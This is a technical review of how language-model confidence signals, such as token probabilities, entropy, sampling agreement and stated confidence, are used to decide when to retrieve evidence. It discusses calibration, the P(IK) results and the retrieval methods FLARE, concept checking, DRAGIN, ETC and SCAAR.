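# Model confidence as a trigger for retrieving evidence and citing sources

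## Confidence signals, calibration and the decision to check a claim

Large language models answer questions from what they learned in training, and some of the answers are wrong. Retrieval can help by searching a collection of documents and adding relevant passages to the model's input, so that the model can use and cite them. But searching takes time. According to *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and Pei, 2026), a call to an external source typically takes 100 to 500 milliseconds, and one research question can trigger hundreds of calls. Searching can also introduce errors, because a misleading passage sometimes causes the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Several systems therefore search only for some questions or claims, chosen by how confident the model appears to be.

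A confidence signal is a number that a program computes from a model's output or behaviour to track whether the answer is correct. A trigger is a rule that starts a search, or a check of a claim, when that number crosses a threshold. Whether a trigger helps depends on how closely the signal tracks correctness and on how a search would change the answer.

### From token probabilities to a score for an answer

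A model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far, and the decoding program picks one. The token probability is the probability the model gave the picked token. Multiplying the token probabilities of an answer gives the probability of that exact string.

The product is only one way to turn a row of token probabilities into a single score. *TRACE* (2026) lists the usual ones as baselines. Here they are for an invented answer of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9:

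| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Product | multiply all four | 0.22 |
| Length-normalised product | fourth root of the product (the geometric mean) | 0.68 |
| Arithmetic mean | add and divide by four | 0.75 |
| Minimum | take the lowest | 0.30 |
| First token | take the first | 0.90 |

The spread from 0.22 to 0.90 comes from one weak token. The product shrinks with every token added, so thirty tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.21, even though none of them had low confidence. Normalising for length by taking the *n*th root removes most of this effect, but *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes length normalisation as an ad hoc fix, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, add that some length effect remains. If long answers are also more often wrong, a score that mainly measures length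 can look like a good error detector. Averaging over a long answer would hide a single weak token, whereas the minimum depends only on the weakest one. *Functional Entropy* (2026), which tests such scores on code, gives the intuition that a single low-confidence token may mark an unreliable output.

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over all the candidate tokens at a step. It is $H = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k$, where $q_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th candidate. If the picked token has probability 0.4 and a single rival has the other 0.6, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If sixty rivals have 0.01 each, the entropy rises to 4.5 bits, though the picked token's probability is the same. Some programs have access to only the top K candidates, so *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, computes the entropy $H_K$ over them, converts it to a confidence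 with $1 - H_K/\log K$, and averages that confidence over the answer.

None of these scores is the probability that the answer is correct. The difference is clear in mathematics, where a model writes out its working and then a final number. Once the working has gone wrong, the model gives the resulting wrong number a probability close to 1. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared scores over the whole solution with scores over the final answer alone, for five open models on three sets of word problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 35% of the hardest set, but the average probability of its answer tokens was about 62 percentage points higher, near 0.97. Averaging over the whole solution gave a smaller error in all fifteen pairings of model and problem set, but Llama-3.1-8B's score on the hardest set was still about 46 points too high.

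### Doubt about facts and choice of wording

A low token probability can mean that the model's probability is split between different answers, or between different wordings of the same answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which all mean the same thing. If a model gives these strings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, all of its probability is on one answer, but the one-word version scores only 0.5. A model that splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "Lyon" also gives "Paris" a score of 0.5.

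Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about fact can also mix within a sentence. In "Parliament passed the act in 1848", the model might have written "approved" instead of "passed", or 1849 instead of 1848. Both alternatives lower the probability of the token used, but only the year affects whether the sentence is true. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* describes one workaround, TokenSAR, which deletes each token in turn, measures how much the meaning of the answer changes, and gives more weight to tokens whose deletion changes it more. This should give the year more weight than the verb, but it requires a second model to judge similarity.

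The problem can grow as models improve. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) drew 200 answers per question and used the entropy of the answers to predict which questions the model could handle. On programming tasks, this worked less well for larger models. They solved harder problems and also wrote more varied correct programs, so varied answers were no longer a reliable sign that a model couldn't solve the problem.

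### Agreement between samples, and confidence in words

Sampling agreement, also called self-consistency, estimates confidence without using token probabilities. The program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the decoding, and measures how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers are "Paris", the score is 0.7. Each extra sample requires another generation. Semantic entropy refines this method by first grouping the samples by meaning, so that paraphrases do not count as disagreement.

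Verbalized confidence is the confidence level a model states in words or numbers when asked. It takes little extra computation to get, and it is often the only confidence signal available to outside developers. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through a commercial gateway in July 2026 and found that none returned usable token probabilities. Lin and colleagues note in their survey that stated levels tend to be high and round.

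### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is calibrated when its values match actual accuracy, so that 80% of the answers with a value of 0.8 are right. Discrimination is whether right answers get higher values than wrong ones, regardless of what the values are. People often confuse the two, but they have different consequences for a retrieval trigger.

Expected calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting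 half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, three right answers at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.5 make six pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

Now take ten answers, five right and five wrong, and two signals.

- Signal A gives 0.95 to every right answer and 0.85 to every wrong one. It ranks perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its calibration error is ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.45, which is dreadful.
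- Signal B gives 0.5 to all ten. Half of them are right, so its calibration error is 0. Its AUROC is 0.5, and it cannot tell any answer from any other.

With signal A, a threshold of 0.9 triggers a search for exactly the five wrong answers, but a designer has to find that threshold by testing several on questions with known answers. A designer who instead read the scores as probabilities of being correct and searched below 0.75 would never search. With signal B, every threshold triggers a search for either all the answers or none. A trigger therefore needs discrimination, but it doesn't need calibration if its threshold is tuned. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) confirmed this with retrieval experiments in which recalibrating the scores without changing their order altered none of the decisions made with tuned thresholds.

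Miscalibration is also the easier fault to fix. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve from raw confidence to observed accuracy on a set of labelled answers, though it can't correct the order in which confidence ranks those answers. Ma and colleagues used it to cut the calibration error for the Llama-3.1-8B answer tokens above from 0.622 to 0.064. They found that as few as 50 labelled examples often reduced the error substantially, at least when the questions in use resembled the examples.

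Calibration error depends on how the confidence values are binned. If both values of signal A fell into one bin, the average confidence would be 0.90 against an accuracy of 0.5, and the error would drop to 0.40 with nothing else changed. Some studies report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which mixes calibration with how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Lower is better, so signal B (0.25) scores better than signal A (0.36) even though B is useless for a trigger.

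### The evidence that models mostly know what they know

Every confidence trigger depends on a model's output containing usable information about the model's own errors. This idea comes from a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which used Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all of the work was on pretrained models that had not yet been trained to be helpful assistants.

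"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports its most favourable result on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed lettered options and the model had only to produce a letter, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters matched how often each option was right. This held across a wide range of benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The researchers would not expect calibration if the model could not see the options, because the probability would then be split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing the last option with "none of the above" also lowered both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model was biased against choosing it.

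For open questions, the model first writes an answer. A new prompt then shows it the question and that answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true". These values were poorly calibrated and typically near 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but became reasonably calibrated with twenty. Showing the model several of its own samples before it judged one of them helped further, mainly on short-answer tasks. For the 52-billion-parameter model, answers with P(True) above one half were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

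The third measure is closest to a search trigger because it doesn't require an answer. P(IK), for "I know", is the chance that the model will answer a given question correctly. The researchers had the model answer each question in the trivia set TriviaQA 30 times, then trained an added output on the model to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. They then tested this predictor on tasks it had not been trained on: arithmetic, guessing the missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA), writing Python functions, and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They also trained a second version on all of these except GSM8K.

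| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

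The results for the predictor trained only on trivia matter most for a deployed trigger. On arithmetic, it ranked questions very well, but its Brier score was not much better than the 0.25 from a constant guess of one half. On LAMBADA, it ranked poorly and scored much worse than the constant guess because it gave low values to everything. A trigger using that signal would have searched for nearly every passage, including the many the model could complete unaided. Most errors on new tasks were likewise underconfidence, which causes unnecessary searches but does not let wrong answers through. On GSM8K, however, the predictor with broader training was better calibrated overall but erred toward overconfidence.

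Two side experiments are relevant to retrieval because they measured how added text changes P(IK), the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer. The large model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the predictor had never been trained on questions with documents attached. Hints containing wrong reasoning also raised P(IK), though less than good hints did.

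The other experiment tested whether P(IK) reflects a particular model's knowledge or only the difficulty of the question. The researchers took two 12-billion-parameter models with different training data and compared their P(IK) scores on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A averaged 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on those only model B could answer. Model B averaged 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on model A's. Each model scored about six points higher on the questions it could answer, so the signal contains some self-knowledge. Much of the rest may well reflect general difficulty, which makes the signal weakest on questions that one model can't answer but another can.

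The "mostly" in the title is fair for pretrained models on tasks like those the predictor was trained on. The paper warned that models trained further for a specific purpose would be less well calibrated, and nearly every model in public use today has had such training.

### When a search is worth its cost

Even if the confidence signal works, deciding whether to search takes more than confidence. Let *p* be the chance that the unaided answer is wrong, *f* the chance that retrieval corrects a wrong answer, *b* the chance that it makes a right answer wrong, and *c* the gain in accuracy that a search must exceed to be worth making (a *c* of 0.05 means that it must add more than five right answers per hundred questions).

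Without retrieval the answer is right with probability 1 − *p*. With retrieval it is right if it was wrong and got fixed, or was right and survived, which comes to *pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*). The difference between the two is the retrieval benefit, and it has to beat the cost:

$$pf - (1-p)b > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{b + c}{f + b}.$$

With *f* = 0.5, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.05, the threshold is 0.15 / 0.6 = 0.25. The system should search whenever the chance of error exceeds 25%, which means when calibrated confidence is below 75%.

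A miscalibrated signal makes the rule fail without any visible sign of error. For example, a model might state 80% confidence on a group of questions that it answers with 40% accuracy. If the system accepts the stated confidence, *p* is 0.2 and the benefit of searching is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.02. This is less than the cost, so the system skips the search. The actual *p* is 0.6, which makes the benefit 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.26 before cost. Over a thousand such questions, skipping the search loses a net 260 correct answers.

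Those figures are invented but not extreme. On 3,000 questions from six standard sets, Sah and colleagues recorded average stated confidence of 0.849 for the OpenAI model, 0.875 for Google's and 0.655 for Anthropic's. The shares of answers that matched the reference exactly were 0.364, 0.375 and 0.232. Exact matching counts some correct answers as wrong because of their phrasing, so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy are smaller, but probably not by enough to close them. Answers given with higher confidence did tend to be better, so confidence was still of some use for ranking them. When the researchers tuned the search thresholds on separate questions, two of the three came out at 1.0, which means searching unless the model states complete certainty.

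Tuning the trigger cannot catch wrong answers that have the highest confidence scores. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) separated confident errors from answers that express doubt, and tested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucination on two models. The detection methods flagged expressions of doubt more often than confident errors. This makes them less useful as a trigger, since readers can already see those for themselves when they read the answer.

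### What confidence leaves out

Confidence estimates *p* but gives no direct information about *f* or *b*, which depend on the documents, the search engine and how the model treats a passage that contradicts it. Dong and colleagues measured how often five retrieved passages corrected a wrong answer and how often they made a right answer wrong, using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They reported both as shares of all questions, so dividing the first share by the error rate gives *f*, and dividing the second by the accuracy gives *b*. The last column applies the rule above with *c* = 0.05.

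| Questions and model | Documents | *f* | *b* | Search when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B | small pool supplied with each question | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| TriviaQA, 8B | 3.5 million Wikipedia passages | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| TriviaQA, 32B | 3.5 million Wikipedia passages | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Natural Questions, 8B | small pool supplied with each question | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
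| Natural Questions, 8B | 3.5 million Wikipedia passages | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The top two rows use the same model and questions, so the confidence is also the same. Only the documents differ, and the right threshold moves from 0.15 to 0.52. If a designer calibrated the signal perfectly on the small pools and then connected the system to Wikipedia, the system would search far too often, and nearly a quarter of the correct answers it checked would become wrong.

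These are averages, and *f* and *b* also vary from question to question. If a question is ambiguous, samples disagree and confidence is low, but the model needs to ask for clarification, and a search does little to help. Kim and colleagues found that errors that persisted through every rephrasing of the question were the hardest to correct, even when the model was given outside knowledge. For these errors, *f* is low and the model's answers show no sign of doubt, so the trigger is unlikely to fire, and a search might not help if it did.

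The rule depends on the benefit of retrieval, so Sah and colleagues tested how well confidence predicts that benefit by answering every question both with and without retrieval. Retrieval improved about 35% of the answers. Low stated confidence identified these with an AUROC of 0.628, only slightly better than chance. A confidence threshold is a sound substitute for the rule only if the benefit falls steadily as confidence rises, which they do not assume.

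The rule also includes no benefit except correctness, but a citation helps a reader who wants to verify an answer even when the answer was already right. If that help is worth *v*, we can subtract *v* from the cost. With *v* = 0.03, the threshold in the first worked example drops from 0.25 to 0.20. This reduction applies only if the cited passage supports the claim.

Finally, getting a confidence signal can be slow. To produce a confidence score before searching, the model must attempt the question unaided, and Dong and colleagues found that this attempt took nearly as long as answering with one passage. If it takes nine-tenths as long, a system that always searches takes 1 unit of time per question, and one that checks confidence first takes an average of 0.9 units plus the share of questions it then searches for. Checking first saves time only if the system skips the search on more than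 nine questions in ten.

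## Searching when a token has low probability: FLARE and concept checking

In 2023, two research groups built systems that monitor token probabilities while a model writes and start a search when a token's probability falls too low. Both used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model for which OpenAI supplied token probabilities to outside developers. Researchers have since refined the idea several times and still use one of the two systems, FLARE, as a baseline.

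If a system decides before the model answers whether to search, it can search only with the words of the question. This is enough for a short factual question, but a request for a summary of Joe Biden's life doesn't indicate that the answer will need the date of a campaign announcement. A system that searches while the model writes can look up each claim as the model reaches it.

### FLARE drafts a sentence before deciding

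Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, short for forward-looking active retrieval. It works sentence by sentence:

1. Search with the user's question, and write the first sentence with the results in the prompt.
2. Draft the next sentence without any documents.
3. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, keep the draft.
4. Otherwise turn the draft into a query, search, and write the sentence again with the new documents in the prompt.
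5. Discard those documents and return to step 2 until the answer ends.

The system never searches when θ is 0 and searches for every sentence when θ is 1. A single token with a probability below θ triggers a search, so long sentences trigger searches more often than short ones. If each token had an independent 2% chance of falling below θ, a ten-token sentence would trigger a search 18% of the time and a thirty-token sentence 45% of the time.

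The draft also serves as the query, so an error in it can mislead the search. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a draft stating that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. A search for the whole sentence may return pages about the wrong university. To avoid this, FLARE can delete every token whose probability is below a second threshold, β, which leaves "Joe Biden attended" as the query. It can also have another model, gpt-3.5-turbo, write a question that the doubtful phrase would answer, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" The two methods performed almost equally well.

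Both methods work only if the wrong words have low probability. If the model had given "University of Pennsylvania" a high probability, FLARE would have kept the sentence without searching. Jiang and colleagues justify the trigger by citing evidence that large models are well calibrated, including the study by Kadavath and colleagues. But that study dealt mostly with pretrained models, and text-davinci-003 had been further trained to follow instructions, so the case for FLARE depends on its own results.

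### How much of FLARE's gain comes from the trigger

The clearest results are on 2WikiMultihopQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?" Jiang and colleagues used 500 of the questions and retrieved passages with BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by matching keywords. Exact match is the percentage of final answers identical to the reference answer.

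| When the system searches | Query | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Never | none | 28.2 |
| Once, before writing | the question | 39.4 |
| Every sentence | previous sentence | 39.0 |
| Every 16 tokens | the last 16 tokens | 43.2 |
| At each sub-question | sub-questions, with hand-written examples | 47.8 |
| Every sentence | draft of the next sentence | 48.8 |
| When a token is below θ (FLARE) | draft with doubtful tokens masked | 51.0 |

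Most of the improvement came from searching at all and from better queries, rather than from the trigger. A single search added 11.2 points. Searching at every sentence with the previous sentence as the query added nothing more, probably because the next sentence is often about a different person or relation. Using a draft of the next sentence as the query instead raised the score from 39.0 to 48.8, and masking the draft's low-probability tokens added about 2 points. Masking uses token probabilities to improve the query, not to decide when to search, so a system could also use it while searching at every sentence.

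On these questions, the trigger mainly reduced the number of searches. Jiang and colleagues varied θ and found that exact match rose until FLARE was searching for about 60% of sentences, then stayed flat as it searched for the rest.

Choosing when to search mattered more on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require general knowledge and some reasoning, such as "Would a pear sink in water?" The model answered 72.9% of the questions correctly without retrieval, 68.6% with one search, and 71.0% when it searched at every sentence using the previous sentence as the query. FLARE reached 77.3%, but its accuracy dropped when it searched for more than half of the sentences, so skipping some searches improved accuracy as well as saving time. However, the test had only 229 questions, and FLARE's lead over no retrieval is about ten questions.

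Jiang and colleagues also used different settings for the two datasets, choosing a θ of 0.8 for 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.4 for StrategyQA based on separate development questions. A draft whose weakest token had a probability of 0.6 would trigger a search on the first dataset but not on the second.

Gains over a single search were much smaller on more open-ended tasks. On ASQA, where the answer must cover every reading of an ambiguous question, exact match rose from 40.0 to 41.3. On WikiAsp, which asks for short encyclopedia-style summaries, a factual consistency score rose from 52.4 to 53.4. There was no significant gain on Wizard of Wikipedia, where conversational replies average about 20 tokens and rarely need several separate facts, or on ELI5, which asks for in-depth answers to open-ended questions. Even a single search did not significantly improve results on ELI5, and Jiang and colleagues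 point to the difficulty of basing such answers on retrieved text and of scoring them.

The FLARE paper also tested a version without a probability threshold, in which the prompt taught the model to write a search command wherever it needed information. The model wrote too few commands, so the researchers raised the probability of the bracket that opens a command. This version scored 42.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with FLARE's 51.0.

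FLARE requires extra computation beyond the searches. The system generates 64 tokens for each draft but keeps only the first sentence. If the draft fails the test, the model writes the sentence again. Because the documents come before the question in the prompt, a simple implementation also has to reprocess the question and the answer so far each time the documents change.

### Checking one concept at a time

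Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, applied the trigger to smaller units: the key concepts in each sentence, such as names, dates and places. After the model writes a sentence, their system prompts it to list these concepts, gives each one a confidence score, and checks the doubtful ones, starting with the lowest-scoring.

In the paper's main example, the model is writing an article about the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler, and its first sentence gives his birthplace as Jupiter, Florida. The system has the model turn this concept into a yes/no question, "Was Rick Mahler born in Jupiter, Florida?", and sends the question to a web search engine. The model then answers the question with the search results in its prompt. The answer is no, so the model uses the same results to rewrite the sentence, changing the birthplace to Austin, Texas. The corrected sentence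 goes back into the prompt before the model writes the next one.

A sentence with three doubtful concepts can need three web searches and nine calls to the model: one to write the sentence, one to list the concepts, three to write questions, three to answer them and one to make the repair. The system stops checking at the first concept that fails, which saves some of this work but can leave another error in the same sentence undetected.

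A concept often has several tokens, so the system needs a way to combine their probabilities. Varshney and colleagues compared the average, the length-normalised product and the minimum, and preferred the minimum because the uncertainty in a name usually falls on its first token. A model that is unsure who the US president is may give "Joe" a low probability, but once it has written "Joe", the token "Biden" is almost certain. If the two probabilities were 0.30 and 0.98, the average would be 0.64 and the normalised product 0.54. Both are above a threshold of 0.5, but the minimum, 0.30, is below it and would trigger a check.

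The measurements supported this choice, though the signal was weak. Varshney and colleagues drew precision-recall curves, which plot the share of flagged items that are wrong (precision) against the share of all errors caught (recall). For concepts, the minimum token probability had the largest area under the curve. For whole sentences, the lowest probability among the concept tokens gave an area of 0.623, against 0.568 for the lowest among all tokens, which suggests that ignoring words outside the concepts helps. But a random ranking would have scored about 0.475, because 47.5% of the sentences contained an error, so the better score was only about 0.15 above chance.

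### What the concept check caught and repaired

Varshney and colleagues asked the model for articles on 150 topics and checked the first five sentences of each by hand. They took the topics from long Wikipedia articles to avoid obscure subjects. On its own, the model made errors in 47.5% of the sentences. Checking and repairing the text as the model wrote it reduced this to 14.5%.

They also tested the check separately, comparing web search with self-questioning, in which the model answers the yes/no question from memory.

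| How the model answers the question | Wrong concepts caught (recall) | Flagged concepts that were wrong (precision) | Correct concepts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 45.9% | 48.0% | 75.0% |
| With web search results | 87.7% | 58.2% | 68.3% |

When the model answered from memory, it missed more than half of the errors, which suggests that it often repeats a false claim when asked about it directly. With web search it caught far more, but about four in ten of the concepts it flagged as wrong were correct.

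Varshney and colleagues measured recall by checking every concept, whatever its probability, so the recall figures do not show how well the trigger works. A system that checks only low-probability concepts catches an error only if the concept's probability is low enough to trigger a check and the check then finds the error. If the trigger selected half of the wrong concepts, and web search detected the same share of those, overall recall would be about 44% instead of 87.7%.

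A trigger that accepts high-probability concepts would miss confident errors. A plot of error rate against probability shows that errors become less common as the probability of a concept's least probable token rises, but roughly three in ten of the most probable concepts were still wrong. The accuracy figures for the checks imply that about a third of all concepts were wrong, so the most probable ones were only slightly more reliable than average.

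The repair step was less reliable than the check. Rewriting fixed 57.6% of the sentences that web search had correctly flagged as wrong. In many of the failures, the model corrected one error and left another. For example, it corrected the motorcycle racer Freddie Frith's birthplace and birth year but still gave the wrong year for the start of his career. In another case, the model had described Harry S. Kennedy as the 35th US president, and it replaced his name with John F. Kennedy's, which made the sentence true but irrelevant to the article. Rewriting introduced errors into only 3.1% of the correct sentences that the check had flagged.

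These figures explain only part of the fall to 14.5%. Checking every concept caught 86% of the sentences with errors, and rewriting fixed 57.6% of those, so together they should remove about half of the errors and leave about 24% of sentences wrong. Much of the rest of the improvement may come from preventing later errors. Varshney and colleagues found that a sentence was more likely to be wrong if an earlier one was, and their system corrects each sentence before the model continues. This is a good reason to check during writing instead of after the answer is finished.

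It's less clear how much the confidence trigger contributed. The paper gives no threshold for the 14.5% run and doesn't report how many concepts the system left unchecked. Since about 30% of the most confident concepts were wrong, such a low error rate would be hard to reach unless the system checked most concepts or early repairs prevented many later errors. The system also had web access, while the model it was compared with did not. In a smaller test on 50 questions that needed several facts, the model alone got 54% wrong, one web search reduced this to 38%, and the full method reduced it to 26%, or six fewer wrong answers than with a single search.

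Varshney and colleagues repeated the article test on ten topics with Vicuna-13B, an open model, and the share of sentences with errors fell from 56% to 18%. They also adapted the check to questions with false premises.

### DRAGIN gives more weight to important words

FLARE treats every token alike, so an unusual choice of verb can trigger a search as easily as a doubtful date. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, tried to separate the two by multiplying three numbers for each token:

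$$\text{score} = \text{entropy} \times \text{attention} \times \text{content word}$$

DRAGIN scores each token by multiplying three numbers. The first is the entropy at the token's position. The second is the most attention that any later token gives it, where attention is the weight that a language model gives to each earlier token when it computes a later one. The third is 0 for common function words, such as "the" and "of", and 1 for all others. DRAGIN searches when a token's score exceeds a threshold.

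In the earlier example, "Parliament passed the act in 1848", suppose the entropy is 1.5 for both "passed" and "1848". If the highest attention is 0.1 for "passed" and 0.6 for "1848", their scores are 0.15 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, only "1848" triggers a search. The word "the" scores 0 whatever its entropy.

DRAGIN then cuts the text at the triggering token and builds a query from the words in the question and the answer so far that received the most attention at that point. The model continues from the cut with three retrieved passages in its prompt. Su and colleagues compared the system with earlier methods on four datasets, including HotpotQA, which also needs facts from several articles, and IIRC, where the question comes with a paragraph that lacks part of the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the open model Llama-2-13B-chat, with the average number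 of searches per question in brackets where Su and colleagues report it.

| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 18.7 | 22.3 | 65.0 | 16.8 |
| One search | 24.5 | 26.3 | 65.4 | 19.6 |
| Search every sentence | 27.0 (3.1) | 26.7 (4.6) | 65.5 (4.9) | 17.1 (4.3) |
| FLARE | 22.4 (1.6) | 18.0 (3.4) | 65.5 (0.6) | 13.8 (5.5) |
| DRAGIN | 30.4 (2.6) | 31.4 (3.5) | 68.9 (4.8) | 18.5 (2.8) |

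DRAGIN scored best on three of the four datasets, but on the fourth, IIRC, a single search scored higher. DRAGIN was not always selective about when to search. On StrategyQA it searched 4.8 times per answer, or about once per sentence, since the answers averaged 4.9 sentences.

As with FLARE, some of the gain came from better queries. When Su and colleagues kept DRAGIN's timing on HotpotQA but used FLARE's query method, the score dropped from 31.4 to 26.2. They tested timing separately on IIRC, giving every method the same kind of query. DRAGIN's timing scored 18.7, against 17.1 for searching at every sentence and 12.8 for FLARE's timing. Replacing BM25 with a neural search model also lowered DRAGIN's HotpotQA score to 26.4, about as much as using FLARE's query method did.

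Su and colleagues ran their own version of FLARE on three smaller open models and four datasets, and it scored lower than no retrieval in nine of the twelve comparisons. This is surprising because Jiang and colleagues had found gains with text-davinci-003 on two of the same datasets. The difference could come from the models' probabilities, the choice of threshold or the implementation. Whatever the cause, the results show that a low-probability trigger can make answers worse when it is moved to another model.

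### ETC looks for changes in uncertainty

A trigger that fires only at a very uncertain token can act too late. The model may already have written the wrong person's name before it reaches a date it is uncertain about. FLARE can correct earlier mistakes in the same sentence because it rewrites the whole draft sentence. DRAGIN keeps everything before the triggering token, so an earlier mistake stays in the text and influences what follows.

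Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, which appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference, proposed a trigger based on how entropy changes from token to token. They call it the entropy-trend constraint, or ETC. It removes common function words and then computes the second difference of the remaining entropies:

$$\Delta^2 H_i = H_{i+2} - 2H_{i+1} + H_i$$

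The second difference measures how abruptly the trend in entropy changes. For entropies of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.6, the steps are 0.1 and 1.3, so the second difference is 1.2. The system averages each second difference with the previous one, giving less weight to whichever is further from the mean so far, so that one odd token is less likely to cause a search. It searches when the absolute value of the result reaches a threshold, which Li and colleagues set between 0.75 and 1.5 depending on the model and dataset.

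Oddly, the formula doesn't trigger a search when uncertainty is steady, since three tokens with a constant entropy of 1.6 give a second difference of zero. It also ignores the sign of the difference, so a sudden drop in uncertainty can trigger a search as easily as a sudden rise.

ETC builds queries the same way as DRAGIN, so comparing them mainly tests the timing of searches. The average scores below combine exact match, word overlap and accuracy on the four datasets in the table above. The search counts are averages over datasets and models. The last two rows come from 100 examples judged by three experts.

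| | DRAGIN | ETC |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, Llama-2-7B | 30.7 | 34.4 |
| Average score, Vicuna-13B | 35.5 | 37.6 |
| Searches per question | 3.31 | 1.29 |
| Searches after an error had appeared | 33% | 22% |
| Redundant searches | 95% | 79% |

ETC scored higher with fewer than half as many searches, and it searched 8.64 tokens earlier on average. On two sets of biomedical questions with Vicuna-13B, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 68.9% and from 51.0% to 54.5%, again with fewer searches. But with Llama-2-13B, ETC's exact match on HotpotQA was 27.5, below DRAGIN's 31.4. For Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues report an average of 42.0, but the individual scores they list average 40.7. A single search before writing averaged 37.5 with that model, better than DRAGIN's 32.0.

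Most of the gain over DRAGIN came from reacting to changes in entropy, and using the second difference seems to add little. A version that used only the change from one token to the next, with the same smoothing, averaged 34.1 with Llama-2-7B, compared with 34.4 for the full method. Removing the smoothing lowered the score to 33.4.

The 95% redundancy figure probably includes searches that failed to improve the answer. Li and colleagues define a redundant search as one made when the model could have answered correctly without it, but the models they tested answered fewer than one in five of these questions correctly without retrieval, so 95% of searches can't have met that definition. Another of their counts does include searches that didn't improve the answer. Of 54 examples in which DRAGIN searched at the first token, only 10 ended with a better answer. If the redundancy figures include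 such searches too, about four in five of ETC's searches still brought no benefit.

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) also supports the idea that the order of uncertain tokens carries information. Its detector is a small neural network trained to find errors from the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step of an answer. It reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) of 0.670, compared with 0.430 for the best classifier that used only summary statistics of the same probabilities. HALT reads the whole answer in both directions, so it works only after the model has finished writing. A version that read from left to right, as a trigger during writing would have to, scored 0.600. Unlike ETC, HALT needs labelled training data (about 60,000 responses here) and a separate detector for each language model.

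### SCAAR needs only token probabilities

DRAGIN and ETC both use attention weights and compute entropy over the model's whole vocabulary, which takes more data than most commercial services provide. *Semantic Contribution-Aware Adaptive Retrieval for Black-Box Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCAAR, a system that uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. It finds the important words much as TokenSAR does, by deleting each word in turn and measuring the change in meaning with a small separate language model. In "Scott Derrickson is an American film director", the words "American" and "film" changed the meaning most.

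SCAAR then adjusts the probability threshold for each word. Important words are meant to get a higher threshold, so that moderate doubt about "American" triggers a search but the same doubt about "is" does not. But the printed formula applies the word's importance as an exponent, which lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.64 for a word of twice the average importance. Either the formula or the description must contain a mistake. The search query consists of the user's question and the most important words of the draft, without the doubtful ones.

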